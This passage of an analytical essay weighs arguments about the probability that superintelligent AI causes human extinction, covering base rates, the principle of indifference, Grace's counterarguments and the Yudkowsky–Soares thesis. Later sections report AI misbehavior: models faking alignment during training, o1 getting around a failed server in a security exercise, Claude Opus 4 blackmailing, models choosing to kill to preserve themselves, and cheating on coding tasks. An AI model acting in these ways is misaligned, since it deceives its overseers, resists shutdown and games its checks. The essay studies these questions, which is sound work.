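For the inventions this gives 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.5%. For the species it gives 12.5 ÷ 13, or about 96%.

Both counts are crude. None of the earlier inventions could make its own plans. As for the count of species, one that gradually evolves into another isn't a victim of its successor, and *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus* or try to make it friendly. Alexander argues that anyone who relies on a base rate has to argue that it is better than the alternatives, and that Cowen hasn't. He doesn't defend the 96% himself.

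A person who can't decide between them could average them. If she gives the species comparison a one-in-ten chance of being the right one, her estimate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 96% ≈ 10%

To get below 1% while keeping both figures, she would have to give the species comparison a weight of about half a percent or less. She would do better to dispute the 96%. Freitas-Groff counted a much wider range of species and got an average of 6.7%, which would lower her estimate to about 1.1%. So she can justify a low estimate, but she has to do it by arguing about which past cases are relevant.

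Optimists also draw on economic history. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, argues that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence. A reader replied that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them all, and asked why that doesn't count as evidence.

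A long record of safety can also end abruptly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken that gets used to a farmer's kindness until the day he wrings its neck. The economist Kaushik Basu applies the example to AI. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, he agrees with Cowen that no one knows what kind of world AI will produce, but he concludes that America should slow down even if China doesn't. Since both start from the same ignorance, they must disagree because of their other beliefs. Like Cowen, Basu doesn't stay agnostic for long. He calls a global dictatorship run by a few super-rich people a "more realistic" scenario than AI agents turning on their creators.

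### Two outcomes, four or a hundred

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to say 50%. His example is the question "are bloxors greeblic?" He argues that anyone who gives a different number can't claim to be relying on uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case.

A 50% probability seems reasonable for a nonsense question such as "Are bloxors greeblic?", because a person who understands neither word has no more reason to say yes than no. She is applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. But the probability she assigns depends on how she lists the possibilities. If she learns that bloxors can be only one of greeblic, frindic or molbic, she can't give each a 50% chance, because the total would be 150%.

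Extinction has the same problem:

| How someone divides the possible outcomes | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or survival | 50% |
| Extinction, survival without control, survival in control but worse off, survival in control and no worse off | 25% |
| Extinction, or any of 99 kinds of survival | 1% |

Each list covers every possible future, and its writer knows no more about one row than another. She could also list 99 ways of dying and one kind of survival, which would put the chance of extinction at 99%. So the principle of indifference supports neither side. Alexander's objection to the list of a hundred alien plans also applies to his 50%, since nothing guarantees that "extinction" and "survival" are equally specific or equally likely. For AI he uses 33% and later 20% instead of 50%, and both figures come from his views about AI.

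Applying the principle to the probability itself doesn't help. Suppose someone thinks that the true chance of extinction could be anything from 0 to 100%, and treats every value as equally likely. Her average is 50%. Now suppose she thinks it could be anything from one in a million to certainty, and treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. Her average is then

(1 − 10⁻⁶) ÷ ln(10⁶) ≈ 7.2%

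If she extends the range down to one in a billion, the average falls only to 4.8%, because the few high values contribute nearly all of it. So the possibility that the probability is one in a billion is no reason to dismiss the risk if it might also be one in ten. But a pessimist could use the same method on the chance of survival. If she treats every order of magnitude from one in a million upwards as equally likely, she gets a 93% chance of extinction.

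### An interval instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person who knows very little shouldn't have a single probability. They represent her opinion with a range instead, an approach called imprecise probability. Alexander would say that a coin with an unknown bias has a 50% chance of landing heads, while she would say "somewhere between 0 and 100%". For extinction given superintelligence, she might say 1% to 60%.

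Ignorance can't show that a risk is low, because calling it low means claiming that the whole interval of probabilities is low. Someone who becomes less sure of what she knows should widen her interval, and widening it can't lower its upper end.

But intervals have costs. She has to defend the ends, and it may be no easier to explain why the top is 60% and not 70% than to defend a single number. New evidence can also leave her with a wider interval than before. Suppose that researchers observe something ten times as probable if superintelligence would kill everyone as if it wouldn't. Multiplying the odds by ten at each end of her interval gives:

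- 1% becomes 9%
- 60% becomes 94%

Both ends have moved up, as they should, but the interval has grown from 59 points wide to 85.

Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% can never learn anything from evidence. However strong the evidence is, her range includes probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that it hardly changes them, so the range stays the same. To learn anything, she has to rule out some probabilities before she sees any evidence, which takes the kind of judgment she was using the range to avoid.

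An interval may also leave her unable to choose. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, an interval of 1% to 60% doesn't settle whether to take it. She needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the range, and someone with the same interval but a different rule could make the opposite choice.

### Why confident pessimists should move too

Cowen directs his agnosticism at people who predict disaster, and he is right that ignorance should make them less confident. If ignorance is a reason to doubt a 0.1% chance of extinction, it is also a reason to doubt a 99% chance. For example, we may yet discover a design for superintelligence that is easy to control.

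A forecaster can allow for the possibility that her argument is wrong by averaging:

estimate = *w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

Here *w* is her confidence in the argument, *q* is the probability of extinction if the argument is right, and *u* is the probability she would assign if it is wrong. Suppose an optimist's argument gives a 0.1% probability of extinction, a pessimist's gives 99%, and each is 80% confident in her own argument.

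| Fallback probability | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 79% |
| 30% | 6% | 85% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% |

Both move towards the fallback, which need not be near 50%. If the fallback is 1%, the optimist's estimate barely changes, while the pessimist's falls by twenty percentage points. If it is 50%, the optimist's estimate rises a hundredfold. Ignorance therefore counts against extreme confidence on both sides, but it doesn't determine where in the middle they should end up.

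Some people's estimates leave no room for error. The podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the Princeton computer scientist) told Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero". He argues that competition will keep any one AI from dominating, because somebody has to pay for every data center. Yet he expects AI to start improving itself within a year, and gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for silicon. If he were 99% sure of his argument about competition, and would say 10% without it, his estimate should be at least one in a thousand. He said that Cowen agrees with him, but in 2023 Cowen called extinction a distant possibility.

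To keep her estimate of the probability of extinction at 99%, a pessimist has to be almost certain of her argument. She can't be that certain if the argument depends on details of a machine nobody has designed, so she needs an argument that holds whatever those details turn out to be.

### The best case for a low figure

Ignorance doesn't make extinction unlikely, but an optimist can still argue, as Pinker has for years, that the case for expecting it is weaker than it sounds. In a passage that Cowen quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker said that people worried about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning on a couple of assumptions, adding "one dubious assumption after another". Cowen called this harsh but not far from his own view.

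Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with an example from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Each detail makes the story more vivid and less probable. If a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance. At 50% each, the chance falls to 0.1%. Detailed forecasts of distant events seldom come true as written, so this one deserves very little weight as a literal prediction. Extinction could still happen another way, so its overall chance is higher than the chance of any one story.

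Vivid stories also spread more easily than dull ones. Cowen's remark that destruction is easier to describe than a working future implies that people would hear compelling stories of doom even if the danger were small. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the AI industry has capitalized on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. The people making the arguments are also self-selected. Someone who finds the case for doom convincing may spend ten years improving it, while someone who finds it silly does other work and never writes down her best objections.

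Some biases also lower people's estimates. *On AI Doom*, an essay on the newsletter Newell Street, points out that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can imagine it. Many find it absurd to imagine that in ten years robots will run everything and everyone will be dead, and they dismiss the idea before hearing the arguments.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the claim becomes. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. AI could indeed reduce other risks, but this comparison still relies on how plausible a story seems. The two outcomes also aren't mutually exclusive, since an AI could prevent a pandemic in one decade and kill everyone in the next.

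Optimists can also object to the habit of never assigning a probability below 1%. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that in large systems probabilities are often very close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. So people shouldn't assume that every unprecedented disaster has at least a 1% chance.

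If 40 coins are known to be fair, the chance that they all land heads is about one in a trillion. But if there is a 1% chance that all 40 have heads on both sides, the chance of 40 heads is about 1%. Similarly, the true chance of extinction might be close to 0 or close to 1, but someone who doesn't know which should give a probability in between. To justify one in a trillion, she has to be almost certain that she has understood the system.

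The argument from selection doesn't require that kind of certainty. Suppose a persuasive case for doom would appear 90% of the time if superintelligence were going to kill everyone, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing such a case should multiply the odds of extinction by only 1.5. A person who started at 1% should go up to 1.5%, and a person who started at 30% to 39%. If selection is so strong that the case would have appeared either way, neither person should change their estimate. An optimist can use selection to explain why a persuasive argument hasn't changed her mind, but she still needs a reason for having started at 1%.

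## Arguments meant to hold however the system is built

A pessimist needs a reason for her starting estimate too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that people can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing how it will get there.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction an "easy call" when it can be made without knowing the details. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they write that "we know where almost all paths lead".

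The path to superintelligence is hard to predict. In a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will need a new approach beyond language models. So they accept LeCun's premise that the design is unknown. Their book includes a story in which an AI kills everyone, but they don't offer it as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they point out that just a few plausible choices make any single path very unlikely.

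A successful argument of this kind would help the forecaster who gave an 80% chance to a route she couldn't describe. Her estimate was 2.75% + 0.8*x*, where *x* is the chance of extinction on that route. If a general argument showed that *x* is at least 50%, her estimate would be at least 42.75%, even if she knew nothing else about the machine.

But the ice cube analogy doesn't show that extinction is easy to predict. People have watched many ice cubes melt, and physics explains why they do. Almost all the ways the molecules could share the available energy correspond to liquid water, and physicists have good evidence for giving every arrangement equal weight. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or has a tested rule for weighting the ways one could turn out.

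Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of a lottery ticket. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning however the buyer chose her numbers, because her choice can't influence the draw. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, test the result and try again. If that steers the outcome even roughly, their method matters a great deal.

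Easy calls can also fail. In their last chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares draw hope from the case of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived in 1972 when her plane broke apart in mid-air.

### The steps of the argument

To show that extinction is an easy call, someone has to argue from facts about AI. The usual argument has five steps:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Goals and intelligence can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
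3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
4. Few goals leave room for people.
5. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to get its way.

None of the steps mentions an architecture. But in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers, looked for gaps in a similar argument. Many of the gaps she found concern facts that depend on the system's design, though she acknowledges that others may be able to fill the gaps.

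### Systems that pursue goals

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, they are describing its behavior. The chess engine Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will also train it to persist when something blocks its way. *Book Review* describes a security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to capture a piece of text from a server, but the server had failed to start. o1 found a way to start the server and have it hand over the text directly.

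Grace replies that "goal-directed" covers very different systems, with a thermostat at one extreme and a utility maximizer at the other. A utility maximizer ranks all possible outcomes and always takes the action it expects to work out best. It would try to control anything that affected its goal. Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot somewhere in between, made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied.

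Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, because customers can hand whole tasks to them. But if strong goal pursuit causes bad side effects, customers will want less of it. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Some people expect AI systems to make themselves more like maximizers, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Grace gives an example of how this could fail. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it compares oranges and pears, so it starts valuing them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failures are probably less common than successful repairs, but she isn't sure.

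This step therefore depends on how a system chooses its actions. It holds by construction for a machine that searches for plans, but may not hold for one that only reacts to its inputs. In 2022 Grace described a possible world where people mostly wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That world looks less likely now that companies sell agents and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But an agent can pursue a task persistently without seeking to control everything that might affect it.

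### Almost any goal

The second step is known as the orthogonality thesis. A commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls that it was a reply to people who thought a sufficiently smart AI would work out what was right and do it. In that role, the thesis depends on hardly any facts about design, because it claims only that an intelligent system with bad goals is possible.

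The orthogonality thesis, which says that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, doesn't show that bad goals are likely. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is possible too. A forecaster needs to know which goals developers will produce, and that depends on how they train the system.

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system that could serve any goal equally well would be costly to build. A system trained from start to finish on one reward learns what matters for that reward and ignores the rest, so it can't easily switch to another. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* recommends asking what to expect from particular design choices, since developers can test that. It says the evidence so far counts against the orthogonality thesis, because systems with narrow goals, such as protein-folding models and chess engines, have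 turned out to have narrow intelligence.

Language models seem to be an exception, since developers can change a model's apparent aims without rebuilding its intelligence. They can train the same model to write code, tutor children or play a villain.

### Resources and the off switch

A system that wanted to cure a disease and one that wanted to win an election would both benefit from more money and computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. People call this overlap instrumental convergence. Grace gives an example of how it leads to conflict. One person wants everything to be red, and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both people, but they will still compete for energy if it is scarce.

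This step depends least on architecture, but it does depend on what kind of goal the system has. A goal that is easy to satisfy completely, or that has a short deadline, gives the system little reason to gather more resources. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve her play.

Suppose a system has a 40% chance of achieving its goal now, or could spend ten years gathering resources and then be certain to achieve it. If it values success 10% less for each year of delay, waiting is worth

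0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so it should act now. If it values success only 1% less for each year of delay, waiting is worth about 90%, so it should gather resources first.

People often plan years ahead but seldom a hundred years, so Grace doubts that companies have much reason to train AI systems to have very long-term goals. But this step also depends on how fast a system can gain power, for example by copying itself onto other computers. If the ten years in the example shrank to a week, even the impatient system would lose only about 0.2% of the value by waiting.

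### Room for people

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a system would have to care about people in just the right way. Suppose one of its billions of preferences is a weak one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

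These are examples, not predictions, and people survive in several of them. They give more support to the claim that a superintelligence's goals could easily make the future bad than to the claim that everyone would die. To argue that extinction would follow, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that most goals contain no concern for people.

Grace thinks developers may not have to match human values so precisely. People's values differ, so a system's values could differ from a person's about as much as her neighbors' do without causing a disaster. Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's old argument that human values are fragile. He imagined an AI that had every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeated the same perfect day forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose,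 but an image model trained on photographs almost never does.

Yudkowsky and Soares now say they don't consider the novelty scenario plausible either, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI before it acted on the mistake. Their main worry is that a system could behave well in training for reasons unrelated to caring about people, then behave differently once it had more options. Acting nice 95% of the time doesn't necessarily mean that a system is 95% nice. Grace accepts that if training produced a system that merely pretended to have the right goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

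So the disagreement is about what training produces. Some people try to settle it by counting the goals a system could end up with. They say many different goals would lead a system to behave well during training, and only a few of them match what its developers wanted, so the system will probably have one of the others. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind about systems that fake good behavior to gain power later. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn.

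Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 questions, and its developers train it on the correct answers to 900. There are 2¹²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁷, ways to answer the other 124, and only one of them is completely right. If the network were equally likely to give any of these sets of answers, it would get about half of the new questions right. But when the answers follow a pattern, real networks often do much better, because training favors some solutions over others.

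Giving every goal equal weight applies the principle of indifference again, and here there is direct evidence against it. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, that nobody should dismiss the possibility of faking without a reason to think training avoids the many goals that could lead to it. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that faking is likely.

The reply based on how networks learn also has limits. Networks do best on new cases that resemble their training. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned a simple pattern, as Belrose and Pope would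 expect, but not the one the researchers intended. Barrett and colleagues add that people dispute how far such results apply to language models.

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* gives an argument for AI danger that doesn't assume goals are drawn at random. A weak AI starts with a useful goal, which shifts slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent. Goals compatible with human life are a thin thread in a space with very many dimensions, so almost any shift moves the AI off it.

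Whether a goal drifts far enough to matter depends on how far it drifts in each direction and how many directions there are. Suppose a goal can drift a distance of 1 before people die, and it drifts by 0.01 in each of *n* independent directions. The total drift is 0.01 × √*n*, which is 0.1 (safe) for 100 directions and 1 (the limit) for 10,000. Nobody knows the real numbers, and better training could reduce the drift.

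### Enough power to win

Someone who has never played chess can predict that Stockfish will beat her without predicting a single move. But a grandmaster who started with an extra queen would expect to beat Stockfish. Grace argues that intelligence, like chess skill, isn't the only thing that decides a contest. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness also help, and an AI system might lack them.

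Grace also doubts that individual cleverness is why people dominate other species. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from what millions of people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So a machine somewhat smarter than any person wouldn't automatically outdo a whole society.

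How strong Grace's objection is depends on what "superintelligence" means. In a passage that Adler quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", but then apply the term to one that beats every individual at almost every mental task. The objection is strong if the AI meets only the second description, but much weaker if it meets the first, which already assumes that the AI can outthink society. The second kind of AI might become the first if many copies of it worked well together, and whether they would depends on the design.

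Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. Adler considers whether developers could get more chances by detecting a failure early and switching the system off. He thinks the problem would remain, because the detection scheme would then have to work the first time, though he is torn about it. Extra safeguards help if they fail for different reasons. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only 0.1% of the time. But a clever adversary might defeat all three in the same way.

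### A case with fewer assumptions

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), Alex Flint tried to argue for concern from fewer assumptions. The simplest arguments of this type don't mention goals. They need only two premises: that superintelligence would have more influence over the future than people do, and that nobody has good grounds for expecting that influence to be compatible with human survival.

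A planning machine, a bundle of reflexes or an economy of trading agents could satisfy both premises. The argument therefore doesn't require counting goals, and Grace's doubts about goal-directedness don't affect it. Her doubts about whether intelligence brings power still apply.

Because the argument is meant to cover any design, it shows only that superintelligence isn't known to be safe, which is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction or a 90% chance. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and a food supply, so most large changes to the Earth would kill them. That would strengthen the argument if the system's changes were random, but its developers would be trying to make them helpful. Estimating how likely the developers are to succeed would require facts about the design, which the argument was meant to do without.

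### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun doesn't dispute that advanced AI will pursue objectives. The system he proposes would use its world model to choose the actions that best met its objective without breaking its guardrails, so it would satisfy the first step of the argument more clearly than a language model does.

He rejects the conclusion because he thinks engineers can choose the objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying, "We can design AI systems to be both superintelligent and submissive to humans." The orthogonality thesis supports him, since it implies that such a system is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI motivated to do what people mean should be possible in principle, but they don't think anyone can realistically build one with today's techniques.

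Hard-wiring works well for rules that engineers can state exactly, such as a speed limit for a robot arm. To apply a rule like "don't harm anyone", however, the system has to predict whether a plan would harm someone, using a world model learned from data. Any error in that model could let a harmful plan through.

A powerful planner would be good at finding such gaps. If the guardrail approves only one harmful plan in a million and the planner considers a billion of them, about a thousand will pass. The planner will choose one of those if it meets the objective better than any safe plan. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for ways around every constraint. They dismiss LeCun's assurance as the "cheerful optimism" familiar from the history of engineering, though Quirk finds that the quotation alone doesn't prove their point.

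LeCun could reply that engineers would find the gaps in weaker systems and close them, as they did with jets. That might work if the stronger systems' plans resembled those of the weaker ones. Working guardrails would protect people only from the systems that had them, but they would refute the most general version of the argument by showing that disaster doesn't follow from every design.

### How well the premises hold up

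Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand the case for a decision. They reconstructed the argument as four claims that must all be true: that superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final.

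An estimate of the chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence assumes the first claim is true. For that estimate to reach 99%, the other three claims would each need a probability of about 99.7%, given that the earlier ones are true. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares, adds "probably" to their conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues then examine several premises behind these claims. They borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a simplification that is true enough to be useful, like a physicist's frictionless surface. They judge all four of these premises true enough, but have doubts about extending some of them:

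| Premise | Reason for accepting it | Does it extend to superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data | Past results fit the trend | The trend might not continue that far |
| Nobody can inspect or list all the goals of a system trained with current techniques | Researchers lack the tools to read them, and behavioral tests are inadequate | High confidence would probably take more theoretical research |
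| Reinforcement learning produces systems that seek power | Power helps a system complete its tasks and earn rewards | No separate doubt raised |
| A powerful misaligned system hides its goals until it is confident of winning | Current systems show awareness of their situation, and revealing the goals would be a disadvantage | No separate doubt raised |

These are the team's judgments about existing evidence, and the third seems too generous. Reinforcement learning can also produce an excellent chess program that pursues no goals beyond the board, so a lot depends on the tasks and on how broadly the system can act. The fourth seems more secure, but it describes what a misaligned system would do and gives no reason to expect one. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss every significant objection to the whole argument.

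### Current methods or any method

Yudkowsky and Soares's main thesis, on page 7 of their book, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". On page 74, they go further and write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Taken literally, this covers every training method anyone could invent. That is hard to reconcile with their view that humanity could one day solve the problem, unless they mean that the solution would be to craft an AI rather than train one.

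Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence concerns current techniques. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers to improve the network's output. Nobody has to understand the result, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted". On the book's website, they explain that gradient descent matters because it determines how engineers can and can't shape modern AI.

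A claim about current methods is easier to check but may stop applying if the methods change. A claim about any method won't lapse, but it is usually harder to check:

| Claim | Can anyone check it now? | If methods change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can't read a trained network's goals | Yes, by trying to read them | Lapses if they can read or write the goals directly |
| Training often instills a goal other than the intended one | Yes, by changing a system's surroundings after training | Researchers must repeat the tests |
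| Almost any long-term goal rewards gaining resources | Partly, with mathematics and simple simulated agents | Still holds, but only for systems that resemble those agents |
| Few possible minds would leave room for people | No, because nobody agrees on how to count minds | Still holds, if it is true at all |

Claims about current methods can still apply after a paradigm changes. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how new a new paradigm would have to be, and lists the landmarks on the way to today's models: deep learning around 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason before answering in 2024. Developers have used gradient descent throughout those years, so a claim about gradient descent would have applied through three major changes, while a claim about chatbots would have applied only since 2022. LeCun's world models are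 also neural networks. If developers switched to his approach, they would probably still have trouble reading what a network has learned, but they would have a new way to give it objectives.

The switch could also be abrupt. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a new paradigm that might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence. The essay calls this belief unusual. If it is right, researchers would have little time to repeat their language-model tests on the new systems.

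Forecasters should therefore weight a claim about current methods by how likely it is to apply to the first superintelligence. Suppose the risk of extinction is 70% if the claim applies and 10% if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 90% sure that it applies should say 64%, and one who is 30% sure should say 28%. Someone who expects AI to redesign itself many times should be closer to 28%. The phrase "present understanding" in the book's thesis is meant to cover that case, because people might understand an AI-designed successor even less than they understand today's models. But the experiments on today's models would be weaker evidence about such a successor, so the argument would have to rely more on the general claims.

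General claims aren't always hard to check. Popper thought a more general claim is easier to refute because it rules out more. For example, the claim that every capable system seeks power applies to systems that exist today, so a single capable system that doesn't seek power would refute it. The claim that every superintelligence would kill everyone is hard to check because no superintelligence exists yet.

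For the same reason, limiting a claim to current methods doesn't always make it testable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that capable AI systems can face an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can rule out every failure. The problem is worse for superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues examine a version of the thesis limited to current techniques, but they still place superintelligence among unprecedented systems for which people can't check the answer or the argument against experience and can only review the quality of the reasoning. The limit lets researchers test some of the premises on today's models, but not whether a superintelligence trained the same way would kill everyone.

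## What can be tested before superintelligence exists

Researchers can use today's models to test a theory of superintelligence only if the theory predicts something about those models. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such prediction. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument can be judged separately from that interest.

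### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has passed tests on existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

This demand is fairer than Andreessen's because a forecaster can meet it before any extinction occurs, as scientists already do for asteroids.

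Barnett and colleagues think the book fails this test. In the chapter on why AI would be misaligned, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and "effectively zero" empirical research. They compare the book's method to theology because the book reasons at length about idealized, extremely powerful beings and explains its concepts through allegories.

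A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that a logical argument is evidence too, and that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a smarter model might think of it too. That is a good reason to worry, but if a theory predicts nothing unusual until the last moment, nobody can gain confidence in it by watching today's models. Its supporters' confidence must rest entirely on reasoning, and people often find mistakes in long arguments only when they test them.

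Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does make some predictions about today's models, though. They claim that training often instills aims the developers didn't intend, and that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will keep looking for ways around obstacles. They offer evidence for both claims.

### Alien drives or human ones

In the book's online appendix, they give six examples of models behaving in ways they think their theory predicts:

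- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

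Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases fit the theory that AI systems have "alien drives" and count against the theory that it's easy to make AI nice.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviors are distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and some, like Hitler, are antisemitic. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. They add that these behaviors are rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic.

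S.K., a writer who answered the essay line by line, points to stranger cases, such as a persona obsessed with spirals that GPT-4o developed, which had users post messages about it on Reddit. Few people have a drive like that. S.K. also says that Grok's outburst followed an instruction from an employee of its developer, xAI, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The employee wasn't trying to make it misbehave. This matters because Barnett and colleagues dismiss some other odd behavior that appears only when users deliberately craft inputs to cause it, and they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs all the time.

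Whether the developers wanted a drive seems to matter more than whether it resembles a human one. Nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people so much, and according to S.K., flattery violates the company's own published rules for its models. The flattery is human-like, but it is also a failure to instill the intended aim. It is evidence that developers don't reliably get what they intend, but much weaker evidence that what they get will be indifferent to human survival.

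Human-like drives may not be safe in a superintelligence either. Another commenter on the essay thought that one superintelligent human would also be a serious danger, because that person would have preferences other people don't share. But Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should also accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans. S.K. answers that a superintelligent human couldn't commit genocide and rebuild civilization alone, and would first have to win over others. AI systems might coordinate much more easily.

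Barnett and colleagues' reply works only if the AI systems are morally similar to the people we would choose to enhance. A system that had learned from both generous people and tyrants would have human-like drives whether it turned out more like the generous people or more like the tyrants.

### Evolution or upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who had surviving offspring, but nobody could easily have predicted that their descendants would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power.

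Barnett and colleagues think this comparison is misleading. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, which makes the network's quirks hard to predict from the original goal. They argue that gradient descent is more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

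S.K. objects that upbringing often fails. Many people have grown up in cultures that condemned sex outside marriage and had it anyway. They could often recite the rule, but knowing it didn't determine what they did when tempted.

Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent controls a network much more precisely than evolution controls a brain. But developers use that control to improve the behavior they measure. If two aims would produce the same behavior throughout training, precise control over the parameters doesn't by itself favor the aim the developers want. The comparison with upbringing gives a reason to expect behavior to carry over to similar situations, but the dispute is mainly about situations unlike those in training.

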